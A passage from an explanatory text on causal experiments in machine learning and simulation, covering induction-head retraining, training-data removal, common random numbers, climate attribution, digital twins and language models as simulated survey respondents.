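In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) obtained a different result for induction heads. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct continuation is 0. Removing any one of the eight heads in the trained network's second layer had almost no effect, except that removing head 3 lowered accuracy by 1 per cent. With only head 3 active in that layer, the network still reached 98 per cent accuracy, and the other heads together could do equally well without it.

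They then retrained the network from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active throughout, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly, so having several induction heads speeds up learning here but isn't necessary for it. An ablation after training could not have shown this, because it doesn't let the network learn the task another way.

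Singh and colleagues also held selected activations at chosen values throughout training to study how the remaining parts develop. They identified three subcircuits that each form smoothly. The full network may improve suddenly because these subcircuits interact: a head that finds the right position helps little until the network can also copy what is there.

### Removing sentences from the training data

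Language models can learn grammatical rules from text that contains few or no direct examples of them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that make this possible. They studied 15 rules, such as the one that makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and the version with "herself" wrong. First they estimated each training sentence's influence from gradients. In essence,

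change in grammar loss without the sentence ≈ (1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the training loss on that sentence, q is the gradient of the grammar loss, H describes the curvature of the training loss and N is the number of sentences. A sentence scores highly if learning from it also improves the model's grammatical preferences.

For each rule, the researchers excluded direct examples and removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5 per cent of the data. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights with the same data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. For every rule and in all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

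The random control shows that having less data does not by itself explain the loss. Dai and colleagues also tested each model on the rules whose evidence they had kept, and accuracy fell by a median of only 0.3 points. The removed sentences therefore matter more for particular rules than for grammar in general. However, the largest losses were mostly for rules that the original models had not learned well.

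A fact is hard to remove from training data because sentences that don't state it may still imply it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that deleting the sentences containing both parts of a fact did not guarantee its absence. It instead deletes every mention of the fact's subject, and uses random deletions to check that the amount of lost text doesn't explain the result. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that removing relevant documents made models less likely to learn a fact but did not always prevent them from learning it.

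### Several seeds, or a single run

Two training runs on the same data give different networks if they start from different random weights or use the data in a different order. Reusing the random seed removes this variation from a comparison, and repeating the comparison with other seeds shows whether the effect depends on the seed.

The number of seeds also limits the strength of the statistical evidence. If removing the influential sentences made no difference, each of Dai and colleagues' five models would be equally likely to show the larger loss for either group of sentences. The probability that all five would show it for the influential sentences is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, which is the smallest p-value that five seeds can give in this test. Their design required about 250 additional training runs, which was feasible because each model had only 67 million weights. Chen and colleagues used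 three seeds for each condition.

For large models, even one more run may be too expensive. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), by Lesci and colleagues, estimates how much a model memorises from a batch of training text by using copies of the network saved during a single run. The ideal comparison would be with the same run without that batch, which nobody has observed. The method uses *difference-in-differences*, a design from econometrics that compares changes over time in a treated group and an untreated one:

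effect = (change on the batch) − (change on held-out text).

Suppose a batch's average log-probability is −3.0 before the model trains on it and −2.5 afterwards, while the average for held-out text rises from −2.8 to −2.6. The estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Comparing only the final values would give 0.1, because the batch started 0.2 lower than the held-out text.

The design assumes that, without training on the batch, performance on both sets of text would have changed by the same amount on average, though one set may be harder than the other. It also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. If the held-out text closely resembles the batch, the model improves on both and the estimate will be too low. The design therefore suits memorisation better than grammar, because learning a grammatical rule improves predictions on almost all text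 and leaves no unaffected text for comparison. To study grammar, researchers have to train the model again.

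## Experiments inside a simulation, and what they say about the world

Researchers can repeat many simulations hundreds of times, while a second training run of a large language model may cost too much. They use simulations to study changes that nobody could make in the real world, or could make only once, such as removing a century of carbon emissions or closing every school in a country.

### Running the experiment

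Many of these simulations are *agent-based models*, in which people, households or firms each follow their own rules and affect one another. Squazzoni and Bianchi's *Exploring Interventions on Social Outcomes with In Silico, Agent-Based Experiments* (2023) describes a simulated community of scientists who divide limited resources between writing papers and reviewing other people's. A policymaker might ask whether publishing reviewers' names, so that they get credit, would reduce the number of good papers that journals wrongly reject. To test this, the experimenter runs a baseline version, changes the rule and runs it again. Chance affects every run, so Squazzoni and Bianchi repeat each setting at least 100 times, with 1,500 steps per run, before comparing results.

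Even when experimenters control every line of a program, they can easily change more than one thing by accident. Stokes, Shrier and Steele (2023), in *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem*, re-examine a textbook simulation of how a function's complexity affects a neural network's ability to learn it. The simpler function had two input variables and the more complex one had ten. The amount of noise also differed, because it had been adjusted to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The number of inputs was therefore a confounder.

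### When the same seed stops matching

Repeating runs averages out chance, but slowly. Suppose the number of infections in a simulated epidemic has a standard deviation of 200 between seeds. With 100 runs of each scenario, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 28, so a policy that prevents 20 infections would be lost in the noise. Researchers therefore often use *common random numbers*: they run both scenarios with the same seeds and compare the runs in pairs. For M pairs,

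variance of the estimated effect = (1/M) · [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)],

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the policy. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to about 9, and a tenth as many runs give the original precision. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, report savings of more than tenfold in some applications.

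The pairing works only if each random number is used for the same purpose in both runs. Overwriting a line of a program can shift which number is used for what, as in the three-line program at the start, and so can the effect of the intervention. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show this with a simulation of people who may catch a disease. Suppose two people each have a 50 per cent risk of infection, and a vaccine lowers person 1's risk to 20 per cent. The program draws one number per person to decide whether they are infected, and another to set the incubation time of anyone who is. Both runs below use the same seed.

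| Random number | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Person 1 is infected (below 0.5) | Person 1 escapes (above 0.2) |
| 0.8 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 escapes (above 0.5) |
| 0.1 | Person 2 is infected (below 0.5) | Not used |

The vaccine seems to have protected person 2 too, although in the model one person's infection cannot affect the other's. Person 2 avoided infection only because the program used the second number instead of the third.

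Averages over many seeds are still correct, because each scenario on its own produces the right distribution of outcomes. But effects on individuals become meaningless, and the covariance between scenarios can turn negative, which makes estimates from reused seeds noisier than estimates from fresh ones. One check is to simulate a placebo. If adding a vaccine with no effect changes anyone's outcome, the random numbers have shifted, but unchanged outcomes don't prove that they are aligned.

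The classic remedy is to give each kind of event a separate stream of random numbers. If infections and incubation times use different streams, person 2 gets the second infection number in both runs. But the problem can return within a stream. On the second day, the program draws a new infection number for person 1 only if that person is still healthy, so the vaccine again changes how many numbers the program uses before it reaches person 2.

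Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2, day 1", so the number doesn't depend on what the program did earlier. The experimenter must decide which events count as the same. Suppose a patient sees one health worker in the baseline run and another in the intervention run. If the label identifies the appointment, both meetings get the same random number, which treats the workers as interchangeable once the model has accounted for their known differences. If the label identifies the patient and the worker, the meetings get different numbers, and the simulation can't provide an individual effect for that appointment.

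With matched numbers, the experimenter can tell how the vaccine would affect each simulated person. Anyone whose number is below 0.2 catches the disease either way, anyone between 0.2 and 0.5 catches it only without the vaccine, and everyone else avoids it either way.

### Two climates, one heatwave

Climate scientists face the fundamental problem of causal inference when they study whether human emissions caused a particular heatwave, because they cannot rerun the planet without those emissions. Instead, they run climate models under two sets of conditions. The *factual* ensemble is a set of runs that includes the greenhouse gases and other influences present in the actual world, and the *counterfactual* ensemble omits the human influences. They define the event, for example as a regional temperature above some threshold, and estimate its probability in the factual ensemble (p₁) and the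 counterfactual ensemble (p₀).

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, distinguish two causal questions that these probabilities can help to answer:

- The *probability of necessary causation* (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without emissions, given that there were emissions and the event did happen.
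- The *probability of sufficient causation* (PS) is the chance that emissions would have produced the event, given that there were no emissions and the event did not happen.

Both concern what the same year would have been like in the other climate, which p₁ and p₀ alone do not reveal. Two assumptions supply the missing information. *Exogeneity* here means that no common cause affects both the emissions and the event. It holds by construction in a climate model, because the experimenter sets the emissions from outside. *Monotonicity* means that emissions never prevent an event that would have happened without them. With both assumptions, and p₁ at least as large as p₀,

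PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

Suppose p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.04, and each of 1,000 years could be observed both with and without emissions. The event happens in both climates in 10 of these years, only with emissions in 30, and in neither climate in 960. With emissions there are 40 events, 30 of which would not have happened without emissions, so PN is 30/40 = 0.75. Without emissions there are 990 years with no event, and emissions would have caused the event in 30 of them, so PS is 30/990, or about 0.03.

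PN is high because the 30 years make up most of the 40 years with an event, and PS is low because the same 30 years are a small fraction of the 990 years without one. Emissions quadruple the risk here, but the event is still rare. Hannart and colleagues compare this kind of case to firing a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hitting a person a kilometre away. The victim would be unhurt without the shot, so PN is close to 1, but such shots almost never hit anyone, so PS is close to 0. A court deciding who is responsible needs PN, and in a civil case the threshold is one half. A policymaker choosing a measure that will reliably achieve its aim is more interested in PS.

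Dropping monotonicity would not change these numbers much. Emissions could have prevented at most the 10 events that happen without them, so PN would lie between 0.75 and 1, and PS between 0.030 and 0.040. Sampling error is a bigger concern. A thousand simulated years without emissions contain 10 events on average, but a sample could easily contain 7 or 13, which would move PN to 0.83 or 0.68. Fitting a curve to the extreme values can give steadier estimates, but the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve, the subject of *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025). Scientists also combine observations with runs from several climate models, which *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) examines.

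In June 2026, the research group World Weather Attribution studied a record heatwave in Western Europe. According to The Straits Times' *Europe’s heatwave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change, scientists say* (2026), the group found that climate change had made the week's night-time temperatures 100 times more likely than two decades earlier. Under the two assumptions, a ratio of 100 gives a PN of 0.99, but this PN is relative to the climate of two decades earlier, which emissions had already warmed. Carbon Brief's *Attribution* page lists a February 2026 report that climate change had made fire weather in Chile and Argentina three times more likely, which corresponds to a PN of about 0.67.

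Neither ratio is enough to calculate PS. If the probability triples from 0.01 to 0.03, PS is about 0.02, but if it triples from 0.3 to 0.9, PS is about 0.86.

The estimand also depends on what the scientists hold fixed. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) keeps the air circulation of the actual event and changes only the level of global warming. It uses a machine-learning model to generate temperatures at two levels of warming, then compares their medians and the shares above a heatwave threshold. This comes closer to measuring the effect of warming on one particular heatwave, but it leaves out any effect that warming had on the circulation.

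All of these estimates depend on a model of the climate. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) therefore recommends pairing simulations with Granger causality, the method that Jonas and Kording tried on their processor. Granger causality needs only observations and produces results quickly after a disaster. It is weaker evidence of causation on its own, but an error in a climate model would not affect it, so agreement between the two methods is informative.

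### A fast substitute for a slow simulation

Agent-based models can take so long to run that policymakers cannot test many options. In such cases, researchers train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that reproduces the totals without following each agent. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) tested whether surrogates also reproduce the effects of interventions.

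Their agent-based model is an epidemic on a square grid, with one person in each cell. A healthy person with k infected neighbours becomes infected at the next step with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

If α is 0.2 and two neighbours are infected, the risk is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Infected people recover with probability β at each step, and recovered people become susceptible again with probability γ. A lockdown sets α to 0 for about five steps, starting between steps 5 and 10.

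The goal is a surrogate that responds to interventions as the grid model does, which is an approximate form of causal abstraction. Dyer and colleagues measure the failure to do so by

abstraction error = average over interventions i of d(τ(grid model under i), surrogate under ω(i)).

Here τ counts the susceptible, infected and recovered people, ω translates an intervention on the grid into one on the surrogate, and d is the KL divergence. Training repeats these steps:

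1. Draw an intervention at random.
2. Run the grid model with it and count the people in each state at every step.
3. Use a small neural network to translate α, β and γ into rates for the surrogate.
4. Adjust the surrogate and the translation so that the surrogate gives those counts a higher probability.

Dyer and colleagues trained three kinds of surrogate. One used the standard epidemic equations, another used a recurrent neural network, and a hybrid fed the equations' output into a recurrent network. They trained one version of each kind on runs without lockdowns, which they call observational, and another on a mixture of runs with and without lockdowns. The table gives the median mean squared error on new runs over five repetitions. The units are scaled, so only the relative sizes matter.

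| Surrogate | Training runs | Error on the mixture | Error on runs without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | No lockdowns | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| Equations | Mixture | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Recurrent network | No lockdowns | 49.4 | 2.9 |
| Recurrent network | Mixture | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Hybrid | No lockdowns | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Hybrid | Mixture | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Someone who tested the surrogates only on runs without lockdowns would have chosen the wrong training data every time. In one example, a lockdown at step 7 sharply reduced infections in the grid model, but the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that infections would rise for a while and then return to roughly the course they would have taken with no lockdown.

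Training on the mixture reduced accuracy on ordinary runs. Dyer and colleagues describe the loss as minor, which is fair for the two surrogates with recurrent networks, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled. This is probably because the equations have no adjustable parts of their own, so the same translation has to work for both lockdowns and ordinary runs.

Dyer and colleagues point out that "observational" is a misnomer, since they set the initial infections and the three rates in every run. In the training runs without lockdowns, they just never changed a rate partway through. The experiment therefore shows that a surrogate trained on some kinds of intervention can fail on a kind it wasn't trained on. A surrogate with a low average error can also have a large error on one policy, so it makes sense to check the preferred policy in the slow model before relying on the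 surrogate.

### Whether a simulation is an experiment

Even a perfect surrogate would only reproduce the grid model. An intervention on a simulator reveals the simulator's causal structure, which may differ from what its builders intended. In the vaccine program, person 1's infection affects person 2's by changing the program's position in the list of random numbers.

Philosophers disagree about whether intervening on a simulation counts as an experiment. In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich describes what she calls the received view, which holds that an experiment requires deliberate intervention on the system of interest. On this view, a climate scientist who changes a simulated atmosphere is not experimenting on the climate, because the intervention is only on a stand-in. The received view also holds that, other things being equal, studies with intervention give better evidence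 than studies without it.

Mikhalevich rejects both claims, partly on the basis of John Snow's study of cholera in 19th-century London. Snow found that infections followed differences in the water supply. Each household's water supply was effectively random with respect to factors such as class, so those factors could not explain the pattern. If Snow had assigned the water himself, the results would have been the same. For Mikhalevich, an experiment requires control over other possible causes, and intervention is only one way to get that control. Fields known as experimental also attract prestige and funding, so researchers in other fields may adopt unsuitable methods to earn the label.

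This argument is stronger for natural experiments than for simulations. Snow did not intervene, but his evidence came from Londoners who had drunk the water. Users of a simulation have almost complete control over it, but its only evidence about the world is what its builders put in or later compare it with. It seems reasonable to call a simulation study an experiment on a program and then ask separately how well the program represents its target.

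One way to test a simulation is to compare its output with real data, which Squazzoni and Bianchi recommend for choosing between rival sets of rules. They also note that different social processes can produce the same effect. A simulation can therefore reproduce the past using the wrong process and mispredict the effect of a policy change.

### Testing a digital twin against records

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, 2023) work out what such a comparison can establish. A *digital twin* is a simulation designed to predict how a real process, such as a patient's illness, will respond to interventions. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would. A twin can meet this definition without predicting each individual case correctly.

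They give the example of a twin for a make of car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. Drivers with old pads know this and avoid braking hard, so hard braking always works in the records, which do not include the age of the pads. A twin that treats every car as if it had new pads therefore matches the data, while a correct twin appears to be wrong.

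More records of the same kind would not identify the effect of hard braking across all the cars, because they cannot show what it would have done for a driver who braked gently. Cornish and colleagues prove that records alone cannot certify a digital twin whenever some people in the data took actions other than the ones in question. Researchers need a further assumption, usually that there are no unrecorded confounders. A randomised trial can guarantee this, but ordinary hospital records rarely satisfy it.

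Records can still refute a twin, because they limit what the truth could be. Suppose 70 per cent of patients received a treatment and 80 per cent of those survived. Nobody knows how the other 30 per cent would have fared with it, but between none and all of them would have survived. If everyone had received the treatment, the survival rate would therefore have been between

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56 and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86.

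A twin that predicts 95 per cent is wrong, whatever the confounders. Predictions of 75 and 60 per cent both fall within the bounds, though at most one of them is right. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Cornish and colleagues extended them to sequences of treatments, conditioning on how patients respond along the way. This can make the bounds much narrower, because a sequence that is rare overall may be common among patients whose condition develops in a particular way.

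They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They looked at two treatments, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, during the first four hours of care. They used 5 per cent of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was either that Pulse's average for a given quantity, in a given group of patients after given treatments, was not too low, or that it was not too high. They tested these on the remaining patients and 26,115 simulated ones, with a correction that kept the chance of rejecting even one true hypothesis at 5 per cent.

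The tests found errors in 10 of 14 quantities. The table shows some of them, with the results from Manski's original bounds for comparison.

| Quantity | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
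| Carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |

Pulse's values tended to be too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer can use the consistent direction of these errors to decide which parts of the simulator to examine.

Comparing the twin directly with the records would have been misleading. In one test of bicarbonate levels, the method rejected Pulse's output although it was close to the recorded average. In another, the output was further from the average but passed. This can happen because the bounds depend on the share of patients who received the treatment. If 98 per cent received it and 80 per cent of them survived, the bounds are 78.4 and 80.4 per cent, so with enough data a prediction of 85 per cent fails. If only 30 per cent received it, with the same survival rate, the bounds are 24 and 94 per cent, so a prediction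 of 50 per cent passes.

A quantity without rejections may therefore be accurate, or the records may contain too little information about it. The results also apply only to patients like those in the data, who came from a single hospital between 2001 and 2012. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) notes that researchers also use Pulse to study ventilator safety and to generate data for learning how to control ventilators. The errors in carbon dioxide pressure are a reason for caution in those uses, but the sepsis study varied only fluids and drugs, so it did not test how Pulse responds to changes in ventilator settings.

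## Language models as simulated experimental subjects

In an agent-based model, programmers write the rules that each simulated person follows. Some researchers now ask a language model how a person would respond instead. They write a prompt describing a person and a situation, vary one detail at random, such as a price or the wording of a message, and treat the model's answers as data on human behaviour. The paired prompts about professors and dogs worked the same way, but they tested the model itself rather than using it as a substitute for people.

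*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) describes two common ways to simulate a participant with a language model. In one, the prompt lists characteristics such as age, gender and education. In the other, the prompt contains a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts, and the simulation is called a digital twin of that person. Both are much cheaper than recruiting participants, and simulated respondents don't tire of long questionnaires.

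### A confounded price

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested the method on a standard problem in economics, the effect of price on demand. They chose 40 grocery and household products and 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times whether a customer who saw the product in a shop would buy it. They put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans.

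The people bought less as the price rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose and then fell, giving a demand curve shaped like an upside-down U. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops.

To find out why, they gave the model the price and asked it to fill in other details. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days before the product expired. These associations are realistic, since a very cheap item may well be close to its expiry date. But in an experiment on people, a randomly chosen price can't change what someone paid last month. A simulated customer has no past outside the prompt, so anything the prompt doesn't specify can vary with the price.

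In the simplest case, the estimated effect of price is

b = β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D),

where D is the price, β is its effect with everything else fixed, and U is everything else that affects the purchase. Random assignment makes the covariance zero for real customers. Suppose an extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, but the model also makes competing products more expensive, which raises the chance by 7 points. The experimenter then measures a fall of only 3 points.

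This experiment validly measures how changing a number in the prompt changes the model's answer, but it is confounded as an estimate of how price affects a customer. The evidence about what causes the confounding is less direct, because the model filled in the missing details in separate prompts and may not have relied on the same details when it answered the purchase question.

### One prompt for two questions

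Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. They define a *prompting strategy* as a function s that turns each question into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions, q₁ and q₂, have different correct answers but produce the same prompt p. The demand study's prompt could be asking either of these:

- Would the customer buy if someone set the price to $5? This is P(Y | do(D)).
- Would the customer buy when the price happens to be $5? This is P(Y | D).

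Their theorem is that no model can answer both questions correctly. The proof is that a model f gives the same answer f(p) to both, so an answer that is right for q₁ is wrong for q₂.

The theorem applies to any model, however advanced, but it doesn't determine which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia think it plausible that models tend to answer the second, because models learn mostly from observational data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bias will persist, because a future model could consistently answer the first question and produce good demand curves from the same prompt.

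### Why more detail can make things worse

The usual remedy for confounding is to control for the confounders, which here means adding them to the prompt. Adding demographic details improved the demand curve but didn't fully correct it. Gui and Toubia then ran a simulation for Coca-Cola in which the prompt also gave the price of a competing product, $8.26. The simulated customers bought the Coca-Cola if it cost $8.26 or less and refused it if it cost more. Real shoppers differ more from one another, and many never look at the other price.

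Psychologists use the term *focalism* for this exaggerated attention to whatever a question mentions. A statistician studying real customers can adjust for a competing price after they have made their decisions, but in a simulation the price has to go into the prompt, where it can affect the decision.

In another test, Gui and Toubia added personal details step by step and compared the simulated purchases with those of a panel of real people. They measured error as the average gap between the simulated and real purchase probabilities.

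| Details in the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic details | 0.225 |
| The above and a score for how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 details, now including patience and risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 details, now including financial literacy and environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 details, now including personality traits | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant detail more than halved the error, but later details reversed most of that gain. Gui and Toubia added the details in only one order, so their results don't separate the effect of the number of details from the effect of their content.

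### Telling the model about the experiment

Experimenters usually keep human participants *blind* by not telling them what the experiment varies. Gui and Toubia recommend unblinding language models. Their unblinded prompt explained that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the design. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by amounts ranging from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

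The two prompts also gave the model different roles, a customer in the blinded prompt and an expert in predicting customers' behaviour in the unblinded one. Some of the improvement may come from this change, and a prompt that changed only the role would have shown how much. GPT-4o-mini's error fell only from 0.532 to 0.397, so its simulated purchase probabilities were still wrong by about 40 percentage points on average.

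Training on human answers helped far more. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on the survey results for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error was 0.134 with blinded prompts throughout and 0.113 with unblinded ones. They then added Amazon purchase records, which omit decisions not to buy, to the training data. The error rose to 0.233 with blinded prompts but only to 0.120 with unblinded ones. Describing where the data came from probably helped the model distinguish the two sources.

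### Predicting the results of real experiments

The strongest evidence for simulated subjects comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's responses in each condition, and the predicted effect was the difference between conditions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as people's forecasts did.

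A model could achieve this by remembering published results. In *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had already argued that the training data should contain nothing from the experiment being simulated, and acknowledged that this is hard to ensure. Hewitt and colleagues therefore separately tested GPT-4 on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so memory doesn't explain the result. Such checks are rare; according to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing people with language models found that only the study by Hewitt and colleagues tested new scenarios.

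The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in Nature in 2026. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reaches similar conclusions. It also includes 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Predictions correlated less strongly with the megastudies' 606 effects, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

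These successes are compatible with the failure in the demand study. A price carries information about the shop, the product and the competition, while a message in a survey experiment may reveal much less about the participant's circumstances. The model may therefore have fewer chances to make wrong assumptions.

Field experiments, which measure behaviour in ordinary life, are a harder test. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially difficult to predict.

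### Wrong sizes and too little variety

Predicted effects can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the true effect. Similarly, GPT-4's estimates in the Nature study were about double the real effects, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

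Several studies cited by Hullman and colleagues found that simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones. This distorts any measure that compares an effect with the spread of the answers. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 5 points among both people and simulated subjects. If the standard deviation is 25 points among people but 10 in the simulation, the standardised effect is 0.2 for people and 0.5 in the simulation. A researcher who wants the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect would need about 400 people per group, but would calculate 64 from the simulated data.

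Low variation also makes it easier to find effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cui and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of effects that were not significant in people. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate for main effects dropped from 77 to 42 per cent. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced only 46 to 63 per cent of interaction effects.

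Accuracy can also differ between groups of people. In the Nature study, accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. In another study, cited by Hullman and colleagues, researchers asked models what it is like to have a certain identity. The models' answers were closer to what outsiders expect members of a group to say than to what the members said themselves.

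### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

Researchers who have no experimental results to compare with often check whether simulated answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check can replace that comparison. It may not, because a model can come close to the real answers and still get the effect wrong. Suppose people score 60 without a message and 62 with it. A model that gives 60 and 66 is much closer to those scores than one that gives 50 and 52, but its effect is three times as large as the real one, while the other model gets the effect right.

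Li and Ji had three small language models simulate each of the 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment that tested 11 ways of changing people's views and actions on climate change. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 to 24 points of two simple regression methods. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the regressions had learned from human answers, which a researcher wouldn't have before running the experiment. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on treatment effects was only 0.10.

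The prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers showed the models how similar people had answered. Using it increased the error in the estimated treatment effect for 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's error for climate-friendly actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason through a person's values, beliefs and norms reduced the error in 8 of the 9 cases, but a researcher who chose prompts only by realism wouldn't consistently have picked that one.

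Effects on actions were the hardest to predict. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the participants but 0.39 in the answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the model partly predicted people's actions from their beliefs. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to reverse their persuasive force. The predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on actions showed no consistent pattern.

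Digital twins have a similar weakness. Hullman and colleagues report that twins of about 2,000 people predicted those people's answers to behavioural economics experiments 88 per cent as well as the people's own earlier answers did. But Gui and Toubia note that the same project reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

### Social science without people

In *Automated Social Science* (2024), Manning, Zhu and Horton automate the whole study. Their system proposes causal hypotheses about a social situation, tests them in experiments on simulated agents and fits a structural causal model to the results. For a negotiation, the model might have an arrow from the buyer's budget to whether the two sides reach a deal.

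Manning, Zhu and Horton argue that language models contain latent information about human behaviour, and that fast, automated exploration could extract it and produce new insights about people. They accept that none of their findings are counterintuitive, but stress that the findings came from simulated experiments, not from asking the model to predict the results. When they did ask for predictions, the predicted effects were on average 13.2 times larger than those in the simulated experiments.

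This gap is good evidence that running the experiments reveals something about the simulated agents that we can't learn just by asking the model, but it doesn't show whether people behave the same way. The prompts can also be ambiguous in Gui and Toubia's sense, because an agent given a larger budget may behave as if it were richer in other ways.

### Where simulated subjects are useful

Piloting is the best-supported use because people still provide the final evidence. GPT-4 can rank effects, which can help researchers choose which of several messages to test. According to Bickley, combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to find faulty questions before people answer them. It examines the simulated respondents' written reasoning to check whether different demographic groups would interpret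 a question the same way. This reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, so it is better for finding possible misunderstandings than for ruling them out.

Simulated answers can also make a real experiment more precise. Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration*, which uses a human sample to correct the model's predictions:

corrected average = average prediction + average of (human answer − prediction for that person).

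Suppose the model's predictions for 10,000 people average 60. For 500 people who also answered the question, the predictions average 61 and the real answers average 52. The corrected average is 60 + (52 − 61) = 51. Correcting the average for each treatment group in this way gives a corrected effect. If the 500 people are a random sample of the same population, the correction removes the model's bias, however large it is.

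The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track differences between individuals. With many predictions and the best weighting, a correlation of 0.3 with the human answers reduces the variance of the estimate by 9 per cent, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by 49 per cent. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such methods help and how to divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

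Simulated answers alone are less well supported as a way to confirm a hypothesis, measure an effect's size or find out what the public thinks. Hullman and colleagues explain that even small errors can bias an estimate if the errors vary with the treatment or with a characteristic under study. In one demonstration they cite, 95 per cent confidence intervals based on labels that were 90 per cent accurate contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

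The case for simulating subjects with language models is weakest for people whom researchers can't survey, because without human answers nobody can measure or correct the model's errors. Some have proposed simulating elites, small minorities and people from the past because researchers can't survey them.
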